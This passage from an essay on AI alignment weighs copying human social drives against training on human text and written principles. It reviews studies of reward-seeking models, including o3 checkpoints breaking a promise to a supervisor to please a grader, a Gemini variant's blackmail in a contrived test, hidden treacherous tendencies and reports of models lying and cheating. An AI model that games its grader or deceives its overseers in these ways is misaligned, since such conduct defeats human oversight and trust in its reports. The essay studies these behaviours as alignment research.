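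This account of status is simpler than Byrnes's argument with Cannell would suggest, since he defended a longer list of innate drives there. If he is right, a few detectors, a predictor, a gate and a multiplication explain much of human social life. Of the proposals so far, it comes closest to giving engineers a simple mechanism to copy from nature, as the Wright brothers copied wing-warping from birds.

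### What Byrnes regards as unsettled

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later steps of his explanation. He is sure about the crude detectors and the general idea of predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the reflex and the gate. He calls the compassion circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The model doesn't explain how the brain calculates f. Byrnes suggests that people come to count as friends partly because good things happen around them, but he expects many other innate circuits to affect f. He doesn't know where in the brain most of the model's parts are. He guesses that the neurons for friend and enemy are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus, and lists five possible regions for the predictor.

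He has changed his mind about several details. He used to think we want admiration from people in proportion to how much we admire them, and now thinks the desire depends on how much seems to be at stake when we deal with them. He notes that the two views often predict the same thing, since we tend to find people we admire a little intimidating. In May 2026 he rewrote the middle of the argument to remove what he called errors and muddled thinking. Revising a new theory is healthy, but these changes also suggest that everyday experience doesn't constrain it very tightly.

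One reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* asked why people don't learn to avoid the unpleasant signal by thinking about something else. If Zoe's misery feels bad, for example, you can stop thinking about Zoe. Byrnes agrees that people do this, citing those who burn out and leave jobs working with traumatised people. He is puzzled that it doesn't happen every time, and offers an explanation in later work. The objection matters for AI because ignoring suffering might also be easier than relieving it for a machine with this circuit.

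The model predicts that someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts reliably to eye contact will care more about admiration, relative to compassion, than most people do. Byrnes guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers fit this pattern, but he says he hasn't checked and that many other factors could hide the effect. Researchers could test the prediction fairly cheaply with questionnaires and measurements of pupil size, although a positive result would also fit other theories.

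The animal evidence is suggestive at best. In one experiment, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In another, rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. Byrnes points out that a simpler drive could explain both results, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat. He found no clear evidence on whether rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they dislike.

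### How far brain maps could test the model

A connectome is a map of every connection between neurons. Biologists have had one for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and for an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, since 2024. In 2025 a consortium published the detailed wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, but it came from the visual cortex, which belongs to the learning subsystem. Researchers have catalogues of cell types in the mouse hypothalamus and brainstem, and coarser maps of which areas send fibres where. Those maps are much less detailed than a wiring diagram of Byrnes's circuit would need to be, and the human equivalents are coarser still.

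Byrnes describes a fairly direct way to look for the social attention reflex. Researchers would find the cells of an innate face detector, use a connectome to list every group of cells they connect to, and study each group in turn. But Byrnes isn't yet sure whether the visual detectors are in the superior colliculus or in a small area next to it, and he distrusts the methods of some published studies. He thinks a full mouse connectome is possible within years, and that with enough funding even a human one could arrive before AGI.

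Even a complete connectome couldn't test the most important claims in Byrnes's model, because they concern timing. In the model, attention shifts, a gate opens and learning stops, all within a fraction of a second. A connectome doesn't show when neurons fire, so researchers would also have to record from the right neurons while one animal notices another. Failing to find a particular group of cells wouldn't refute the model, because Byrnes says that a single variable in his diagrams might correspond to one group of neurons, two groups, or no separate group at all. Current maps can therefore suggest where to look, but they can't show whether the model is right.

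### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Designers could also study people's behaviour instead of their brains. Inverse reinforcement learning, which computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that explains an agent's recorded behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their view that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a list of actions. A reward function can also carry over to new situations. Engineers have used the method to infer what drivers care about from recorded trips, then used the result to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads.

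Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good. Watching the agent in several environments helps narrow down the candidates. The same review describes a proof that, if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward will carry over to new environments even when the data don't completely identify the reward.

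Such methods need to assume something about how well the agent pursues its rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward function R into behaviour a planner, p. If π is the agent's behaviour, or policy, then

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann even suppose the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more watching can't help.

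Imagine someone who can choose salad or cake at lunch and again late at night. They always choose salad at lunch and cake at night. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What an AI serving that reward would offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Picks the best option at lunch and the worst at night | Salad 1, cake 0 | Salad both times |
| Perfect rationality | Always picks the best option | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 otherwise | Salad at lunch, cake at night |
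| Perfect irrationality | Always picks the worst option | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 otherwise | Cake at lunch, salad at night |
| Pure habit | Does the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |

A fifth explanation reverses both halves of the first. In it, the person dislikes salad, picks the worst option at lunch and picks the best at night. An AI that believed this would offer cake both times. All five explanations predict every meal correctly.

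### Why the shortest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, and description length gives a precise measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't rule out bad explanations of human behaviour, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, so the shortest explanation may not be the right one.

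Take the shortest planner and reward that produce the behaviour, and let K be their combined length. Running that program gives π. A few more instructions turn π into the rule "reward whatever π does", and a few more add a planner that always picks the highest reward. If these instructions take c bits, the explanation in which the person is perfectly rational has a length of at most

K + c

The same reasoning applies to perfect irrationality and pure habit. Reversing the signs of any planner and its reward also takes only a few instructions, so the correct explanation always has an opposite of nearly the same length.

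Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that the right explanation is considerably longer than the bad ones. A correct account of someone's mistakes would need a great many details. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an explanation that labels some of them as mistakes must contain information about whoever did the labelling.

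This part of the argument is weaker. The digits affect behaviour, so every explanation of the behaviour, even a bad one, has to encode their effect. The shortest description might be the mechanism that actually produces the behaviour. A similar argument would imply that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, which most people would find hard to accept.

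But the objection doesn't help much in practice. Even if the right explanation were the shortest, its opposite would be only a few bits longer. That difference is too small for an AI to rely on when choosing between our values and their reverse, because a change of programming language could make the opposite explanation shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that an AI can't choose a safe compromise if no reward function can be ruled out. Whatever the AI does, it will fall short of the best result under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

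### Breaking the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that we share assumptions we didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as rational and which wishes are likely. Some are very short. "People don't usually aim for what they hate" takes about one bit and rules out the perfectly irrational eater. But similar bad explanations remain, such as a person who is perfectly rational except on Tuesdays, so a designer would need a general account of human error. If our own account is partly innate, designers would have to copy that too.

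A method can fit a person's behaviour and still infer the wrong reward if its assumption about how people choose is wrong. Many methods assume that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward. If someone picks tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%, such a method assigns tea a reward ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 units, higher than coffee's. It gives the same result if the person never wants coffee and picks it only by misreading the label. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour fits this kind of model if every action has some chance of happening, and that the resulting reward need not be the agent's own.

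*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes theoretical work showing that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, even a tiny mistake about how someone plans can produce an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward.

Their own method replaces the assumption with examples. They train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards so that it can infer the reward behind new behaviour of the same kind. The method did almost as well as possible on a standard test with flawed planners, and it could learn from very poor demonstrations on simulated robot tasks. But for human drives, nobody has known rewards to train on. An experimenter who pays people to hit a target knows roughly what they are trying to do, but can't assign someone a known amount of sympathy.

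Brain data could provide some information that behaviour doesn't. Weak will and a real preference for cake at night must differ somewhere in the brain, even if they lead to the same meals. Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a further rule for inferring preferences from it. That seems right if the AI's job is to give people what they want. Brain recordings can't determine whether the pleasure of eating the cake counts for more than the regret the next morning, so someone would have to decide.

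To copy a drive, designers only need to know which circuits cause which effects, and experimenters can find this out by changing the circuits, as they did with the receptors in voles. The theorem is therefore a much smaller obstacle to Byrnes's programme than to inferring rewards from behaviour, where it is a serious one. Studying the brain is also better suited to finding innate drives, because even a perfect inference from an adult's behaviour would include wants learned since birth.

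### Editing the copy

A perfect copy of human drives would include some that most people would rather leave out. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that designers should treat human social instincts as a starting point and not copy them slavishly, since nobody wants an AI with bloodlust or teenage angst, and a machine would lack a human body and upbringing.

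Some edits look simple in Byrnes's model. He divides the rewards from the circuit into four kinds. Sympathy Reward comes from a friend's happiness, and Approval Reward from a friend's good opinion of you. Schadenfreude Reward comes from an enemy's suffering, and Provocation Reward makes you want to pick fights. Making f always positive would remove the last two. Byrnes thinks an AI with this edit could still resist bullies, because sympathy for their victims and ordinary planning would be enough.

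Even this edit could cause damage, because the predictor learns to recognise feelings in others by first matching them to its own. An AI that had never felt spite might therefore misread spiteful people. Byrnes suggests that designers might have to include spite at a very low level, include it only during training, or find some other way to teach the AI about it.

Status-seeking is harder to remove because it comes from the same circuit as compassion, and Byrnes wants to keep some of it. He thinks an AI with only Sympathy Reward would care about nothing except how people feel, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In humans, Approval Reward also produces pride, respect for norms and respect for what other people want. But an AI that simply wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it.

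The two rewards would therefore need suitable strengths. Byrnes argues that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some setting in between should work. This is plausible but doesn't follow, because as the strength rises, sympathy might become dangerous before it becomes useful. Designers would also have to adjust the detectors, since the AI may be indifferent to some people if the detectors respond to too little, and may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they respond to too much.

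An AI that wants a particular person's approval may also learn only to seem honest, because every reward it gets will involve that person expressing approval, but not every one will involve honesty. Byrnes prefers a less direct method, based partly on his own temperament. He would make the AI innately dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. It might then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Such an AI would study the risks from advanced AI and tell people what it found, even if they disliked it. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan, but also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

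He admits that nobody who knew a lot about AI but nothing about humans would propose such a convoluted design. That is a good argument for studying people, because studying them can suggest designs that designers would otherwise never consider. But his evidence that this design works is mostly introspection, and many people who love understanding things are not especially honest.

Designers would also have to build the predictor into a machine. They could give the AI emotions and let it learn to recognise them as humans do, or they could let it watch people, then search its network for concepts of human feelings and label them by hand. Byrnes leans towards the second method but sees a dilemma. If training on the labels continues indefinitely, the AI will eventually meet situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If training stops, the AI's concepts will keep changing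 and the old connections may lose their meaning. Either method would benefit from a full model of human emotions, which he thinks might require a human connectome and "a ton of interpretative labor".

Copying could still make the search much smaller. If designers had the right circuit and only had to choose one of ten strengths for sympathy, one of ten for approval, and whether to include spite, they would have 200 candidates, compared with 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ in a blind search through four-kilobyte files. Testing 200 candidates might be feasible even if each needed a simulated childhood.

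Natural variation among people could narrow the choice further. Byrnes plans to compare his model with personality research to find out how differences in the strength of innate drives lead to different adult personalities. But each edit takes the design further from any human who has ever lived. Nobody has grown up unable to see anyone as an enemy, for example, so human experience can't show how an AI with that edit would behave.

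## Whether training on human data and written principles avoids the problem

The developers of today's language models trained a network to predict human-written text, then adjusted it with ratings and written principles. They never wrote out human drives or searched for them. If this training reliably produces systems that care about people, designers have another way to get the answer, and the argument's fifth premise fails.

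### The optimistic case

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose had already made much of the same case that year in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Like the argument about AI designers, that piece starts from the small size of the genome, but it reaches the opposite conclusion.

Her first premise is that our reward system must be simple because it has to fit in the genome. The second is that it works even though its signals are easy to trick. Nearly everyone grows up with empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge, and she thinks an anthropologist 100,000 years ago might have predicted that these would last. The third is that developers have finer tools than parents or evolution. They can read and change every connection in a network, while parents can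 only offer examples, rewards and punishments. She concludes that similarly simple reward functions could give an AI the right motives, at least up to human level. She adds that developers already use learned reward functions far too large to fit in a genome.

The first two premises look broadly right, although a designer wouldn't want everything on her list. But they show only that some simple reward function works for human learners in human surroundings, which the argument about AI designers already grants. Byrnes makes this objection in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), asking "Who cares if there's a simple solution, when we don't know what it is?" He guesses that the drives that matter for AI safety, such as compassion, would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, and says nobody knows what those lines are.

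One reader suggested that if the drives are simple, and researchers can experiment on an AI and look inside it, reproducing the drives should take less theory and less trial and error. That is true up to a point, but the researchers would still need a good test of each candidate.

Byrnes also considers whether developers might approximate innate drives without knowing what they are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. That network might pick up something as simple as human drives, but Byrnes replies that it learns what adults prefer, which is quite different. He thinks the innate drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and signalling pathways in the hypothalamus, whereas RLHF captures something closer to an adult's sense of humour.

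Byrnes seems right about this, but the point may help the optimists. An AI that acted on the preferences of decent adults would meet the looser target of caring about people by whatever means, and nobody would need to know how laughter works. Byrnes says he might agree that RLHF captures adult preferences well, but he wants people to leave innate drives out of the argument. Without them, the optimistic case depends on how good the developers' tools are and how much the human data supplies.

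### Sparse and dense feedback

Pope's main point about the tools is that gradient descent provides more feedback than evolution does. Evolution adjusts a genome according to how many descendants an animal leaves, and it can't write what the animal saw or thought into its offspring's genes. Meanwhile, the animal's brain learns from its senses throughout its life, and Pope estimates that this involves billions of times as much optimisation as evolution. On this view, it's unsurprising that people ended up wanting things that selection never favoured. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself after every batch of examples, so Pope thinks evolution is a poor guide to how AI training will turn out.

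Training on human data supplies far more bits than natural selection did. Kimura estimated that our lineage has accumulated about 10⁸ bits through selection since the start of the Cambrian. A large language model may train on ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each supplied one bit, the total would be 10¹³ bits, 100,000 times as much. Most of those bits concern grammar and facts rather than motives, but much of natural selection was also unrelated to motives.

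*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a related comparison with dogs. Breeders wanted good companions, but no part of a dog's genome encodes the concept of what people want from a dog. Similarly, taming the Siberian foxes took at most fifteen bytes of selection, far too little to describe what people want from a fox. Gradient descent has proved far better at instilling concepts that complicated.

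The advantage shrinks later in training, though. In reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and then receive a single score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information about the whole attempt, so the developer's position is closer to evolution's. Developers can also grade the model's written reasoning, which evolution could not do with an animal's thoughts, but those grades have to be right too.

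Dense feedback also improves only what it measures. Belrose argues that gradient descent would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, because the plan doesn't improve the model's ratings and gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions. Byrnes objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. But he attributes this to brains editing desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent, so the objection may not apply to today's networks. Belrose's argument doesn't cover plans that improve ratings, such as working out what the grader wants to see and supplying it.

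### A specification in plain English

The instruction "Be honest and kind" is eighteen characters long. It can serve as a specification because a language model has already learned from human text how people use those words. In conditional description length, the trained model is the side information. The full description, including the model, might take hundreds of gigabytes. But gradient descent computes the model from the text, and anyone can write the instruction at the first attempt, so neither part has to be found by blind trial.

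Training on text also avoids the symbol grounding problem, because developers can train the network first and then refer in English to concepts it already has, without knowing where in the network those concepts are.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes gives a made-up example of how much training on text contributes. A network with random connections might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof when asked. Training on text raises the chance to one in a thousand, RLHF to one in a hundred, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. In bits of selection, the text contributes 156, RLHF about three and the final stage about five. The text's share is therefore about 95%, while Byrnes's own rough figure is 99%.

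The last eight bits could still determine what the model is trying to do. They raised the chance of a proof from one in a thousand to 30%, and they could raise the chance of some rare form of cheating by as much. A stage of training that adds little to a model's abilities might therefore change its motives a great deal.

### Turning prose into reward

A principle written in a prompt affects one conversation, but to train a model on it, developers have to turn it into a reward. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec, both in ordinary prose. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model chooses which of two answers better fits a written principle. Developers use those choices to train another network to score answers, and the scores become the reward. In a related method that OpenAI described in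 2024, a judge model reads the company's safety rules and scores answers against them. As one reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* puts it, another language model interprets the document to produce the training signal.

The reward function is then the written principles together with the judge. The principles may be short, but the judge has billions of connections, and nobody fully understands what they compute. Someone who writes "be honest" knows what people mean by it, but knows only roughly which answers the judge will mark down. Byrnes's objection to "negative reward for lying" also applies to written principles, because the judge can't penalise a lie it doesn't detect.

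Written principles are also only one influence on a model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind researchers Engels and Nanda (2026) attribute many of a model's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. Engels and Nanda examined three traits that a version of Gemini with only this kind of training had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

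Deleting the examples that show a bad trait is the obvious remedy, but it often worked surprisingly poorly. For date confusion and blackmail, researchers found small sets of prompts where replacing the teacher model removed the behaviour and deleting the prompts did not. They conclude that a good trait should be fairly easy to pass on once some teacher has it, which is encouraging for a developer who already has one well-behaved model. However, the same process can pass on traits that nobody specified or wanted, and the researchers still can't say which features of the examples carry them.

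### Testing whom a model tries to please

If the principles are good and the grader interprets them well, a model that wants to do what its developers intend will score highly, but so will a model that wants to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second kind a reward-seeker. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

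The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and training manuals, about a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority rewards, not how AI models behave, so neither copy could just imitate what it read. Stating the preferences in a prompt might not work, because a capable model could take the statement for a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

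If R is how often a copy uses a given style, the gap is

R(grader likes it, users don't) − R(users like it, grader doesn't)

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The styles were trivial choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

Using two opposed authorities matters because a model can obey one authority in order to please another. In preliminary tests with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. With two opposed authorities, the method correctly identified which one each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

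They then tested checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, while choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. A further test tested honesty by having the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted.

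| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about two at the early checkpoint and nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the main effect came from documents saying that honesty would score well, which made it honest. Someone who saw only the 9% rate might have thought the model had good values.

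These results don't show that a model trained on a constitution seeks reward, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. This was a course project on one family of models, and Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been lighter than o3's. Still, the result suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

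For Anthropic's models the evidence is more indirect. Højmark and colleagues cite the company's finding that around 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. A model can represent its grader without valuing the grader's approval, but the drop in reward suggests that this model was using the representation.

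### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

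A simplified calculation shows how training in varied environments can favor a general strategy of working out what the grader wants over habits suited to particular environments. Suppose each round of training multiplies the weight of whatever worked by 1.01, and the general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit. After a thousand rounds in one environment, thesuitable habit and the general strategy have both grown by a factor of about 21,000, so the strategy still has a thousandth of the habit's weight. If the thousand rounds are instead split evenly among a hundred environments that each need a different habit, each habit gets ten rounds and grows by only about 10%. The general strategy still grows in all thousand rounds and ends with about nineteen times the weight of each habit.

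The mathematics comes partly from biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how strongly selection favours each candidate, and a bar means an average. Suppose half of a model's attempts show some trait, and training gives those attempts a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%. In the toy experiment, the reward function never mentioned the trait. The trait still rose when it was correlated with what the reward did measure, and fell when the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait at all, it could not change.

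That last result is another reason the human text matters. Reinforcement learning can much more easily select behaviour that a model already produces, and human writing contains many examples of honesty and many of people telling examiners what they want to hear.

Training an agent under many different conditions might make its drives more robust, but it could also favour the wrong motive, which is seeking reward. If an agent has learned to run to the right when it should be collecting a coin, moving the coin around will expose the mistake. A reward-seeker doesn't make that kind of mistake, because it looks for whatever the grader is rewarding each time.

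But doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy that works wherever the grader is right, so variety alone should favour it about as much as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only on tasks where the grader is wrong, so the outcome depends on how often graders make mistakes and how common each motive was at the start. The framework and the toy models indicate the direction of the training pressure under their assumptions, but they don't show that reward-seeking has prevailed, or will prevail, in any model that people use.

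### If reinforcement learning takes over

Byrnes thinks today's language models mostly are as nice as they seem, because of how they learn. When the next letter in its training text is "a", a network learns to output "a". People don't learn like this. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he gives the example of seeing someone queue for ice cream. You learn that queuing gets you ice cream, but you have no reason to queue unless you like ice cream or want to fit in, and the desire to fit in comes from innate social drives. A language model copies human behaviour without needing such a drive, and the behaviour it copies includes kindness, which in humans usually doesn't turn into betrayal when circumstances change.

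Later training can change the mix of behaviours that a model learns from human text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after training on text 60% of a model's behaviour is reliably nice, 5% is nice only until betrayal would benefit the model, and 35% is grumpy or incoherent. RLHF removes most of the last group, but human raters can't tell the first two apart, so about 8% of the nice behaviour is still treacherous. Reinforcement learning on hard problems then rewards success by whatever means, and Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share. He cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation. He thinks developers can reduce the damage, for example by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but doesn't know if they can eliminate it.

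Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to be of a different kind, which he calls brain-like AGI. They would learn by reinforcement from their own experience, using a reward function written in code, and would not imitate human text. In this process, only the reward function could make them nice, so the argument about AI designers would apply fully to such systems.

Pope and Belrose expect powerful AI to come from roughly the current method of training models to predict human data and then fine-tuning them. Byrnes agrees that many of their optimistic claims would be plausible in that case, though he also finds some pessimistic accounts of that future plausible. Belrose says the case for optimism holds whenever developers adjust a network directly with methods like gradient descent, even if the AI doesn't resemble a language model. If a system keeps learning after release, she says,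 developers can test it as it learns.

This is a reasonable defence of the tools, but the tools don't replace the human data. Gradient descent improves a network on whatever criterion someone supplies. A language model gets most of its information about caring for people, and most of its caring behaviour, from human text. Without that text, designers would have to write the criterion themselves, and better tools wouldn't show them what to write.

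Byrnes's reasons for expecting a new kind of AI are open to question. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that a person learns to drive with minimal instruction, while driverless cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and five billion dollars. His readers replied that a learner driver already has years of everyday experience, and that roads are designed for human drivers. Language models have also kept improving, to the point of finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so it isn't obvious that anyone will need to abandon them.

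Systems that begin with human text could still gradually become more like what Byrnes fears. Højmark and colleagues note that the leading companies keep increasing the amount of reinforcement learning they do. Such systems could therefore get more of their behaviour from rewards for results, and Byrnes thinks concern about deception should grow accordingly.

How much of the original niceness would survive may depend on how firmly it is established beforehand. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, looks at the properties a model brings from its earlier training into heavy reinforcement learning. One of its themes is that common behaviours become more common, because the model tries them more often and they have more chances to earn reward. That would help a mostly honest model stay honest, whereas varied training could help a rare strategy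 overtake common habits. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by teaching a model its constitution, then repeating the test with the contrasting documents at intervals during reinforcement learning.
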